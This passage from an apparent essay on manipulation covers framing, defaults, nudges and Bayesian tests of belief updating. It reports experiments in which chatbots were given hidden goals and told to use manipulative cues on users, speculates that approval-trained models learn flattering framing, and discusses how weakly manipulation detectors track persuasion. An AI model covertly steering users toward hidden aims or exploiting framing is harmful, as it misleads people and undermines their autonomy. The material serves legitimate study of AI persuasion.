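Later work has made these results look much less secure. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found an average correlation of only 0.05, or a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger for a photograph of a single child in poverty, which is close to the original design. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed those data and found signs of publication bias in favour of studies that found an effect. They then repeated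 the original experiment with a much larger sample of 1,004 people and found no effect, though the donations were hypothetical, so the replication doesn't rule out an effect on real gifts.

If the original result did hold, the definitions would classify Rokia's letter differently. Bayes' rule alone does not make the letter manipulative, because it promised that the money would go to Rokia, and preferring to help a child one can picture is not an error about probability. The people who read both the story and the statistics gave 40% less than those who read only the story, which is harder to justify because the statistics did not change Rokia's need. A donor could sensibly give less if she concluded from the statistics that her money would achieve little. Otherwise, one of these groups was probably giving an amount that did not fit what its members wanted, but Bayes' rule does not show which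 group, because it does not determine how much anyone should want to help.

On the bypassing view, the letter looks manipulative, because the large gifts seem to have depended on donors not stopping to calculate. People who had learned about the effect gave less. On Tarsney's account, this is some evidence that donors would not endorse the larger gifts on reflection, although a short warning is far from the long study he has in mind. Klenk would call the letter manipulative if the charity chose the picture only because pictures raise more money, however needy Rokia was.

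Someone who thinks emotions can be fitting might conclude instead that the people who gave $1.14 responded badly, because if one hungry child deserves $2.38 worth of concern, millions deserve at least as much. The warning did not noticeably increase giving to the larger group. On this view, reflection made people callous, and the photograph helped them feel a more fitting level of concern. This seems at least as plausible as the view that the photograph misled them, so a drop in giving after reflection is weak evidence of manipulation.

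### Accurate and relevant appeals

AI developers need a rule that a chatbot can apply without settling this dispute. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, lets Claude influence people by "appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are accurate and relevant". The same passage forbids techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases".

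Anthropic does not define "accurate" or "relevant" there. A natural reading is that an appeal is accurate if its facts are true and the feeling is in proportion to them, and relevant if those facts bear on the decision. The photograph of the flooded kitchen would be accurate if failing machines do sometimes cause that much damage and the customer does not conclude that most of them do. It would be relevant if the warranty covers flood damage. If the warranty covers only the repair, the photograph shows a loss she would have to bear anyway, so it should not influence her even if it is accurate. By the same rule, the brother's reminder about the unpaid loan is accurate and relevant, his lie is inaccurate, and his use of a two-year-old grievance to borrow the car is irrelevant.

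The rule fits the view that emotions can be apt responses to reasons better than it fits either of the main definitions. One could use Bayes' rule to check the facts and the probabilities, but not to judge whether guilt is in proportion to a broken promise. Anthropic's definition of manipulation comes from the bypassing view, since it refers to influence through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". The rule and the definition are consistent only if a fitting emotion counts as an exercise of rational agency. Even then, they can classify the same case differently, because the seller who shows an accurate photograph and allows five minutes to decide could satisfy the rule while leaving the customer no time to reason.

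Anthropic also says that Claude should never use appeals to self-interest, such as bribery, to convince people that something is true. A bribe can be a reason to do something, but it is not evidence for a claim. The same distinction ought to apply to fear. The cost of a flood is a reason to buy insurance, but it is not evidence that the machine will fail.

The constitution also gives an example about guilt, in which someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and the owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic does not want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done. Claude could point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. The remark about hindsight can correct an exaggerated judgment of blame, so a Bayesian could approve of it. The remark about grief mainly changes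 how the owner feels about the facts, so it can be judged only by whether that feeling is fitting.

Anthropic asks Claude to treat its replies as policies by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. A chatbot that shows every customer the flooded kitchen gives none of them evidence about their own machine, and will frighten some far more than others. The honesty rules cover only Claude's sincere statements, so if a charity asks Claude to write Rokia's letter, Claude should decide whether to help based on Anthropic's harm-avoidance rules.

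OpenAI approaches the question through the user's own choices. Its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy", a commitment that does not single out emotional appeals. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, the company has since reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its "prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as the user's decision.

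This is closer to Tarsney's standard of what a person would endorse on reflection, with a safeguard against a chatbot acting on its own guess about what that person would endorse. In the warranty case, it would favour telling the frightened customer what the warranty covers and suggesting that she wait. It is less helpful in deciding whether to show her the photograph, since a prompt to imagine tomorrow's regret is itself an appeal to emotion. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

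OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. These documents are therefore not evidence of how often chatbots frighten or shame their users, which researchers have to measure in trials.

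## Is framing manipulative?

Psychologists call it *framing* when a speaker changes what people choose by presenting the same facts or options in different words or a different order. The doctor in Gorin's example did this when he told his patient about a treatment's 10% death rate instead of its 90% survival rate.

The Bayesian definition seems to settle such cases quickly. Both figures convey the same fact, so a literal Bayesian reaches the same posterior from either and makes the same choice. If the patient would accept the treatment after hearing one figure but refuse it after hearing the other, one of her choices must differ from the Bayesian's. Under this definition, a speaker who picks the wording that leads to that choice is manipulating her.

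### The disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known evidence of framing in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Some read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, others in terms of deaths. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly modified version in which the same people answered both questions.

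| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option, 1981 | Chose the sure option, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 71% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% | 55% |

The gap is much smaller in the newer version, perhaps because each person saw both wordings. The newer result also covers only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a fairly hard comprehension question. Still, the wording affected choices in both versions, which violates *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Tversky and his co-authors called this principle "normatively unassailable".

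Even so, a speaker who exploits the effect does not clearly count as manipulative under the Bayesian definition. Every option saves 200 people on average, so a listener who cares only about the average is indifferent between them. Her Bayesian counterpart therefore has no single best choice, and the outcome test can't determine whether she was manipulated. If the sure option saved 201 people, the counterpart would always take it, and a speaker who got the real listener to gamble by describing the options in terms of deaths would have manipulated her.

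McKenzie and colleagues think people's preferences are often less exact than this. Someone might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having a precise price in mind. Neither buying it nor leaving it would then be a mistake, whether it was priced at $14 or $15. In the disease problem, a person may want to be sure that some people survive and also want everyone to have a chance, without having decided which matters more. The wording then determines which option she chooses.

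If that is right, the speaker is not manipulative under the definition, because whatever she chooses is no worse than her counterpart's choice. This seems acceptable in the hat example. It is more troubling if a health official always gets the programme he favours by choosing how to describe it, because he is then deciding a question that the public should have decided.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

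Another reply is that listeners are often right to react to wording. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if each must be true whenever the other is. They are *information equivalent* if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker used. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so "half empty" and "half full" are logically equivalent but not information equivalent.

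By Bayes' rule, if speakers are more likely to use a certain wording when some background fact is true, hearing that wording should raise the listener's probability for the fact. A strategic Bayesian should therefore respond to frames.

In one of the experiments Sher and McKenzie describe in *Framing effects and rationality*, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had weighted some of the dice so that unexpected results were common. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of people whose die had one black side reported how often black came up, compared with 36% of people whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more than they expected.

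Suppose a listener hears that a die "came up black three out of six times" and initially thinks it equally likely that black was the rare colour or the common one. She should now conclude

$$P(\text{black was rare} \mid \text{“black”}) = \frac{0.83}{0.83 + 0.36} \approx 0.70$$

If the speaker had reported the same result in terms of white, she should have put the probability at about 21%.

Listeners pick up such hints without thinking about them. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup and an empty one, had them pour water from one into the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. Questionnaires afterwards showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

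Frames can also reveal what the speaker thinks. In an earlier study, people playing research supervisors gave more money to a team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie told other participants that a team was either superb or dreadful, gave them the same record in either case, and asked them to describe the team. People were more likely to mention successes when the team was superb. A supervisor who gives more to a team with "30 successes" is therefore responding to evidence of the speaker's opinion.

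McKenzie and colleagues also describe a basketball study that tested whether these inferences cause the framing effect. People valued a player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60% of shots". A second group guessed how a typical player performs, and those who had read "made" tended to guess lower. A third group read both figures and one guess from the second group. Their valuations showed a similar effect, although they hadn't seen the player's record framed either way. Knowledgeable fans, who already knew what was typical, showed a much smaller effect, but on a medical question they showed as strong a framing effect as anyone else.

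These experiments show that listeners often move in the right direction, but not that they move by the right amount, so a speaker could still exploit a patient who treats a weak hint as a strong one. The disease problem is also harder to explain this way, because the same frame applies to both options and would have to favour one of them. Sher and McKenzie offer some preliminary evidence that it does. They gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people described the gamble using both lives and deaths, unlike the original wording. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that leaked information explains the effect.

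The evidence is also mixed under Tarsney's standard, which depends on what people would endorse on reflection. Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which 31% to 53% of the people who showed the effect in the disease problem did not think they should have treated the two versions alike. In a newer experiment, just over half of the participants thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether her doctor said "80% cured" or "20% remain sick". Arguments for and against made no significant difference.

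### Defaults as advice

The *default* is the option people get if they do nothing. Carroll and colleagues attribute the success of opt-out organ donation to inertia, but people may also take the default as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein tested this idea in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving (*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, 2006).

Some participants played policymakers and chose a default. Those who were willing to donate their organs, and who thought others should too, were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen. They thought that a policymaker who made donation the default was more likely to be a donor himself and to think that people ought to donate. The researchers conclude that such inferences explain part of the effect of defaults, so inertia may also contribute.

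*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a preregistered replication and extension with 602 Americans. Participants drew conclusions about a policymaker's attitude even when he had set no default. They also saw a default of not enrolling as closer to having no default than a default of enrolling. A company that signs customers up for a warranty unless they object is therefore probably sending a stronger signal than one that lets them opt in. If customers keep the warranty because they assume the company thinks it suits them, but the company chose the default for profit, they have acted on implied advice that the company did not sincerely give.

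### Do nudges give reasons?

Defaults are a standard example of a *nudge*, a change to how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or changing their incentives. Critics say that nudges manipulate people by bypassing their reason. Defenders often concede that nudges do this but reply that people's reason is bypassed all the time anyway. The philosopher Neil Levy disputes that nudges bypass reason. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental processes whose function is to respond to such reasons.

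Candidates get a small advantage from appearing first on a ballot, which is a hard case for Levy. Election officials usually order the names alphabetically or by lot, so a candidate's position is no reason to vote for her. Levy accepts this but argues that a process can have the function of responding to reasons even if it sometimes responds to something that isn't one. He also thinks people can respond to a reason without recognising it, as the participants who chose the right cup without knowing why seem to have done.

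In an earlier paper, *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy counts a process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. He thinks the processes by which people weigh testimony according to its source very plausibly qualify. Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* examines the opposite worry, that being nudged undermines a person's ability to reason well.

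Levy's argument is a good answer to the claim that all nudges bypass reason, but it does much less to defend a speaker who sends a false signal. Trusting a default works well when the people who set defaults mean well, just as trusting a mechanic works well when he is right 99% of the time. Someone who sets a default against his customers' interests relies on their trust in defaults, which normally serves them well, and his nudge gives them a bad reason that looks like a good one.

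### Insincere frames and language models

A frame chosen insincerely can mislead even a good Bayesian. Suppose somebody pays the person rolling the die to report the number of blacks whatever happens. A listener who doesn't know this will still move from 50% to 70%, although the wording gives her no evidence. A listener who reasoned strategically from the same information would make the same mistake.

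Similarly, a surgeon might say "90% survive" about an operation that is worse than the alternatives. The figure is true, but the wording falsely suggests that the operation is a good choice. If the standard is a literal Bayesian, who ignores wording, the surgeon has manipulated any patient whose choice depends on the wording, but so has an honest surgeon who uses the same words because he thinks the operation is good. If the standard is a strategic Bayesian who knows only what the patient knows, neither surgeon has manipulated the patient. The disclosure condition counts only the first surgeon as manipulative, because a Bayesian who knew how each surgeon chose his words would consider the honest one's hint and ignore the other's.

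A language model's wording is harder to interpret. The model learned from human writing, so it may talk about survival in the same situations as people do, and its wording would then carry the same hint. But it may also copy the user's wording. A patient who asks about her risk of dying is likely to get a mortality figure, which reflects her question rather than the quality of the treatment. If training rewarded the model for answers that users liked, it may have learned to describe both good and bad treatments in positive terms.

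An optimiser that tests several wordings and keeps the one that sells the most warranties is a clearer case. Its choice is evidence of how earlier customers reacted, but not of whether the warranty is worth buying. McKenzie and colleagues point out that frames carry no information when experimenters assign them at random. The optimiser's frame is more dangerous than a random one because the optimiser selects it for its effect on people who may assume a sincere speaker chose it.

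People can also pick up a hint that nobody intended. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 597 Americans read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which suggests that boys set the standard, and the other said that boys do as well as girls. The researchers then asked which group was naturally more skilled.

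| Participants | Chose boys after "girls do as well as boys" | Chose boys after "boys do as well as girls" |
|---|---|---|
| Did not name these sentences as an influence | 77% | 35% |
| Named them as an influence | 51% | 29% |

People who did better on a separate test of reading between the lines were more likely to favour the group that the wording treated as the standard. Their skill misled them here, because the researchers had assigned the wording at random. A language model could mislead readers in the same way by repeating a common phrase, whatever it would say about boys and girls if asked directly. The effect was smaller among people who named the sentences as an influence, which suggests that some of them noticed the implication and rejected it. A second experiment supports this, since recognising the influence reduced the effect only when there was a stereotype to reject.

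A tester could measure how much information a model's choice of frame carries. She could give the model pairs of fact sheets about a treatment with an 85% survival rate, one saying that the usual survival rate is 70% and the other that it is 95%, and ask for a one-sentence description. If the model talks about survival equally often in both cases, its choice of frame carries no information about how the treatment compares with the usual rate. The Bayesian counterpart should then ignore the frame, and the tester can count any effect on users as an error. If the model's choice does depend on the usual rate, the tester can calculate how much the frame should change a user's beliefs, as with the die.

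### Supplying a way to read the evidence

Some frames interpret the facts instead of rewording them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a speaker who adds no new data. He offers the listener a *model*, an account of how likely her existing data would be under each hypothesis. She adopts it if, given her prior, it fits the data better than her own account does, and then updates by Bayes' rule as if it were true.

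Suppose a customer thinks that her washing machine has a 10% chance of failing, and that failing and healthy machines both rattle at random in half of all washes. It rattled in the second and fourth of her four washes. She thinks this pattern is equally likely either way, so she stays at 10%. The seller notices that those two loads were towels. He tells her that failing machines always rattle with towels and never with anything else, while healthy ones rattle at random.

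| | Her own account | The seller's account |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this pattern if the machine will fail | 1/16 | 1 |
| Chance of this pattern if it will not | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Overall chance of this pattern | about 6% | about 16% |
| Risk of failure, given this pattern | 10% | 64% |

The seller's account fits the data 2.5 times as well as the customer's, so she adopts it, even though he has told her nothing new about her own machine. Her probability moves to 64%, and she buys the warranty, which is worth having above 40%.

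He could have done this with any pattern. If the machine had rattled in the first and third washes, he could have blamed hot water. For each of the 16 possible patterns, a theory that failing machines always produce exactly that pattern would take her from 10% to 64%. But a Bayesian who starts at 10% cannot expect every possible observation to take her to 64%. Once she knows that the seller would have had a theory for any pattern, the fact that he has one should not change her estimate.

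This suggests that adopting the theory was a departure from Bayesian updating, but that is hard to prove from a single conversation. Bayes' rule tells people how to revise the probabilities of hypotheses they have already considered, but not what to do when they hear of a new one. A tester could suppose that the customer had given the seller's theory some probability in advance. She should buy the warranty only if that probability was at least one in three. If it was 1%, her estimate should rise only to about 11%. But if she had never thought about towels and bearings, she had no such probability, and the tester has to invent one. Garber's model of logical discovery has the same gap.

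Learning from better explanations is also normal. A mechanic who knew from experience that failing machines behave this way could say the same thing as the seller, and the customer would be right to believe him. Wojtowicz shows that his result about selecting facts also holds for supplying models. He thinks this helps explain why people accept other people's interpretations even when all the facts are public. Doing so is sensible for someone with limited time.

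The customer checks how well the theory fits, but the seller chose it for its fit. She doesn't see rival theories, such as that all machines rattle with towels because towels are heavy. This rival predicts her four washes with certainty, so it fits far better than the seller's theory, and it leaves her risk at 10%. A chatbot that offers an interpretation could be required to give the best rival as well. A tester could also check whether the chatbot would have offered a different theory, leading to the same purchase, if the data had been different.

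### When every wording tilts the choice

A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and even if he gives both the survival rate and the death rate, one has to come first. Because some framing is unavoidable, some defenders of nudges conclude that framing a choice deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. The reply seems right, though it doesn't tell the surgeon which words to use.

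If any effect of wording is an error, a doctor should look for the description that affects patients least. He could say that out of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die. McKenzie and colleagues mention a 1995 study in which the disease problem's framing effect disappeared once the sure option stated both how many people would be saved and how many would not.

If wording carries information, the surgeon should say whatever he would naturally say to a colleague. If he thinks the operation is better than the alternatives, "90% survive" is an honest hint, and a carefully neutral description would withhold it. Levy would go further, since he thinks that refusing to nudge can itself threaten autonomy by denying people good reasons. Klenk would ask whether the surgeon chose his words to help the patient see her reasons, which either description could do. If her preferences are unsettled, he could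 describe the operation both ways and let her work out what matters to her.

A chatbot has less reason to rely on hints, because its users can't tell why it chose particular words. It could instead state the comparison that a human speaker's wording would only suggest, for example that 85% of patients survive with the new treatment and 70% with the old one. A user can check that claim, and if it is false, a rule against lying covers it.

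## What experiments on AI persuasion can show

To apply the Bayesian definition to a real conversation, a tester has to know what an ideal Bayesian would have believed, and she can rarely calculate that except in cases as simple as the washing machine. Economists have a test that partly avoids this problem, because it can show that people's beliefs are moving in a way a Bayesian's would not, even if nobody knows what they ought to believe.

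### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much a person changes her mind with how much surer she becomes. If she gives something a probability *p*, her *uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero when she is certain. Her *movement* is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. For a Bayesian, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty, whatever evidence she sees.

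In their example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps track of the chance that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Her belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, then 50%, then 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, then 50%, then 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, then 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, then 0% | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16, and ends at zero.

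The proof takes one line of algebra. When a belief changes from *p* to *p′*,

$$\underbrace{(p'-p)^2}_{\text{movement}} - \underbrace{[\,p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\,]}_{\text{fall in uncertainty}} = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

A Bayesian's new belief equals her old one on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. If it averages more than zero, the person's beliefs tend to move towards 50%.

The customer who ignores base rates starts at 10%, then goes to 80% if her machine rattles and 20% if it doesn't. Since 26 machines in 100 rattle, her average movement is 0.135, but her uncertainty rises by 0.07. For a Bayesian customer, both the movement and the fall in uncertainty are 0.015. A tester who recorded the beliefs of many customers who ignore base rates would notice the excess movement without knowing how often sound machines rattle. In Augenblick and Rabin's model of a single piece of evidence, base-rate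 neglect and over-reaction always produce too much movement, while under-reaction and giving the prior too much weight always produce too little.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a stable trait. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, came close to passing the test once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

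Nobody was trying to manipulate these forecasters, so a 20% excess after a conversation with a chatbot would not be evidence of manipulation. A tester would need a comparison group that followed the same questions without the chatbot.

The test also misses some kinds of influence. When someone's starting belief is exactly 50%, 2*p* − 1 is zero, so the test detects no error however the belief changes. A chatbot that moved every undecided person to 75% would pass, although a Bayesian who starts at 50% could never expect to end up at 75%. The test would work badly on the people Costello and colleagues recruited, who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A tester who knows which way the speaker is pushing could check whether beliefs move that way on average. She would need many claims, some true and some false, because everybody may rightly move in the same direction on a single claim.

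The beliefs must also be probabilities of something that is either true or false. Suppose a customer's estimate of a repair bill swings between 200 and 900 several times. This would be strange if bills never exceeded 1,000, but not if they could reach 100,000. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian could have produced any series of estimates of this kind. Probabilities are different because they can't go below 0 or above 1. Many persuasion experiments ask people how much they agree with a statement, and 70% agreement with "social media are making people stupid" is not obviously a probability of anything.

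The tester doesn't need to know the right prior, but a listener with a false prior can still fail the test. Suppose 30% of machines fail and a customer thinks that only 10% do. She updates perfectly after listening for the rattle. Her average movement is 0.020, and her uncertainty rises by 0.007, so she fails the test. The test therefore checks both the accuracy of her prior and her updating, whereas the Bayesian definition concerns only her updating.

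### Error or distrust?

Even when a tester knows the prior and the stated likelihoods, she may mistake distrust for bad reasoning. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe a listener who follows Bayes' rule but doubts that the information comes from the source as described. She gives the official description a weight τ, her degree of trust. If σ is the official likelihood of the evidence and ρ is its likelihood under whatever else she suspects, she uses

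$$\tau\,\sigma + (1-\tau)\,\rho$$

Suppose the customer hears that 80% of failing machines and 20% of sound ones rattle. She thinks there is a 50% chance that these figures are worthless, in which case half of all machines rattle whether or not they will fail. Averaging the two possibilities, she puts the chance of a rattle at 65% for a failing machine and 35% for a sound one, so a rattle raises her estimate that the machine will fail from 10% to 17%. An observer who assumes that she trusts the figures will expect 31% and conclude that she under-reacts.

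A customer who goes to 80% could still be updating as a Bayesian if she distrusts the official figures, just as she could if she held an odd belief about the seller. For example, she might give the figures a weight of about 14% and otherwise believe that all failing machines rattle and no others do. Hardly anyone believes this, but her answer of 80% is consistent with it.

Noor and Yang show how further observations could reveal whether a listener is distrustful. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters in Bayes' rule and in the established models of biased updating that they review, including Grether's. A distrustful listener also considers how rare the evidence is. Noor and Yang's example is a text message asking for money. A relative asks twice as often when in need as when not, and so does an acquaintance, but the acquaintance hardly ever asks. A scammer always asks, so the listener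 has more reason to distrust a request in the acquaintance's name.

Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender is in need and a 1% chance that the message is a scam. A request from the relative, who asks two-thirds of the time when in need, raises her estimate of need to 66%. A request from the acquaintance, who asks 2 times in 10,000 when in need, leaves it at about 50%, because that request is much more likely to be a scam. If she trusted the messages completely, she would reach 67% in both cases.

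An experimenter could use this in the shop by telling some customers about a rattle that occurs in 80% of failing machines and 20% of sound ones, and others about a smell that occurs in 8% of failing machines and 2% of sound ones. Both signs are four times as common in failing machines, so a customer with one of Grether's biases would respond equally to them. The distrustful customer above would put the chance of failure at 17% after hearing about the rattle but only 11% after hearing about the smell. A planned series of reactions can therefore sometimes separate error from distrust, though a single reaction can't.

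Distrust seems to be common. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the source of the information. It is therefore risky to treat every gap between a chatbot user's beliefs and the textbook posterior as bad reasoning. If the user has good reasons to be wary, a measure of the degree of manipulation that assumes complete trust will count her caution as an error, and a chatbot that talked her out of it would appear to have helped.

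### Cues and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues instead looked for manipulative cues in what the AI said. They built on the earlier Google DeepMind definition, under which manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information, so the cues they counted are closer to the bypassing view than to the Bayesian one.

The researchers ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a topic, learned more about it, and rated their view again. About a third read one-sided cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues with half of the participants who talked to it, and not to deceive anyone or invent information with the other half.

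The table gives the share of people who started on the opposite side and ended up on the side the cards or the chatbot favoured.

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy experiments, the share of replies containing a cue more than tripled when the chatbot was told to use cues, but the two chatbots did not differ significantly in how many minds they changed. They did not differ significantly in finance either, but in health the instruction made a difference. The experiments also gave people chances to act on their views. In the policy experiments, 40% of people who talked to the cue-using chatbot were willing to sign a petition, compared with 39% of those who talked to the other chatbot and 34% of the card readers. Donations did not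 differ significantly between the groups.

People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to sow doubt about other sources were associated with more change. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

On the bypassing view, the chatbot that used cues behaved worse whether or not it persuaded more people. Akbulut and colleagues agree, since they count the attempt itself as a harm to the decision process. The Bayesian definition covers only influence that succeeds, and the results don't show how much of that influence would count as manipulation, because nobody calculated what a Bayesian would have concluded.

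In the policy experiments, the researchers wrote six arguments for each side and showed each card reader one set, with no chatbot involved. Suppose every argument, taken at face value, multiplies the reader's odds by 1.3. A literal Bayesian who starts at 50% would reach 83%. A strategic Bayesian who knew that six equally good arguments existed for the other side would stay at 50%. Depending on which Bayesian the readers are compared with, either none or nearly all of their changes of mind could count as manipulation.

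The finance experiments come closer to having a right answer. Participants had to divide imaginary money between a stable fund and a riskier one to make the most profit over five years, and they saw each fund's expected gain. A Bayesian who believed the descriptions would put everything into the fund with the higher expected gain. The chatbot recommended the stable fund to some people and the risky one to others, so under the outcome test one recommendation would count as manipulation and the other would not. The main results combine the two groups.

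A figure like 30.3% also makes cue counts look more exact than they are. The language model that counted the cues was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a harder set, made up mostly of replies that an earlier version had flagged. When experts labelled some of the hard cases, their agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and their agreement with lay raters was slightly below zero. With simulated users, cues appeared in 64.5% of the cue-using chatbot's replies, about twice the rate with real people. A developer who relied on simulated users would probably overestimate how often its chatbot uses cues with real people.

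### Do manipulation detectors predict changes of mind?

Akbulut and colleagues found a loose link between cues and persuasion for one model. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing methods of detecting manipulation could predict how much people's beliefs would change.

In one experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Four of the chatbot's six versions used manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden aim. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as selling something or making the user dependent, and two had an aim that was good for the user. The remaining two versions had no hidden aim. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings changed by about 16 points on average in one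 direction or the other. When the aim was harmful, the odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high.

The researchers then scored every conversation with nine measures taken from four earlier detection methods. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the change in belief, and that correlation was weak, at 0.14. Measures of truthfulness, fairness and specific manipulation tactics had correlations close to zero. Language models did better when asked to predict each person's final rating directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But their typical error was still 20 points or more, compared with a standard deviation of about 22 for the changes in belief.

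The detectors may still detect manipulation. Most of them classify what a speaker says, and on the bypassing view a speaker can attempt manipulation without changing anyone's mind. Shen and colleagues make this point. The Bayesian definition doesn't support comparing detectors with changes in ratings either. An honest chatbot that teaches someone a lot will also change her ratings, so a perfect detector of manipulation should ignore some of the largest changes. It would have to predict the distance between her new belief and the right one, and for a statement such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes" nobody knows what the right belief is.

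The versions with a good hidden aim are the most useful for comparing definitions, because they resemble the kindly shopkeeper who flashes a picture to correct a customer's estimate. The chatbot used the same manipulative tactics for good aims as for harmful ones, so both are manipulation under the bypassing view. Some of the conversations with a good aim might not count as manipulation under the Bayesian outcome test or Tarsney's account. To find out which, the researchers would need questions with known answers, or ratings from people who had studied each question at length.

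Shen and colleagues mention *DeliberationBench*, a study by Hewitt and colleagues that provides something like the second kind of evidence. It compared the changes that language models caused in political opinions with the results of deliberative polls, in which people give their views after studying and discussing an issue. The two tended to go in the same direction. On Tarsney's account, this is somewhat reassuring, although the average doesn't rule out that the models moved some people away from what they would have concluded themselves.

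Human judges also find tactics hard to label. Two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of the chatbot's messages in a sample. They agreed much more on whether the chatbot was pursuing a hidden aim, which suggests that testers might do better to look for the aim than for the tactic. This favours accounts like Klenk's, at least in practice, though an aim is easier to see in a whole conversation than in the single replies that monitoring systems often have to judge.

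### Persuasion by facts

If guilt and fear add little, facts may be what persuades people. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in 2025, in which the density of facts in a model's replies affected persuasion more than personalisation or the model's size did. They also cite Lin and colleagues, whose chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

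On the bypassing view, this is mostly good news, because a listener can assess facts, but it is less reassuring under the Bayesian definition. Whether the listener updated by the right amount depends on whether the facts were true, how the chatbot selected them and how many others it could have found. Ten facts in a reply may look like ten independent pieces of evidence when they all come from one survey. A listener who counts them separately makes the same mistake as the customer who counts one loose part twice.

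A false statistic may look the same to a listener as a true one and change her beliefs just as much, but a fact-checker can tell them apart without any theory of manipulation. Testers therefore have to measure accuracy separately from persuasion, especially for models trained only to persuade, like the simulated Old Bailey prosecutors.

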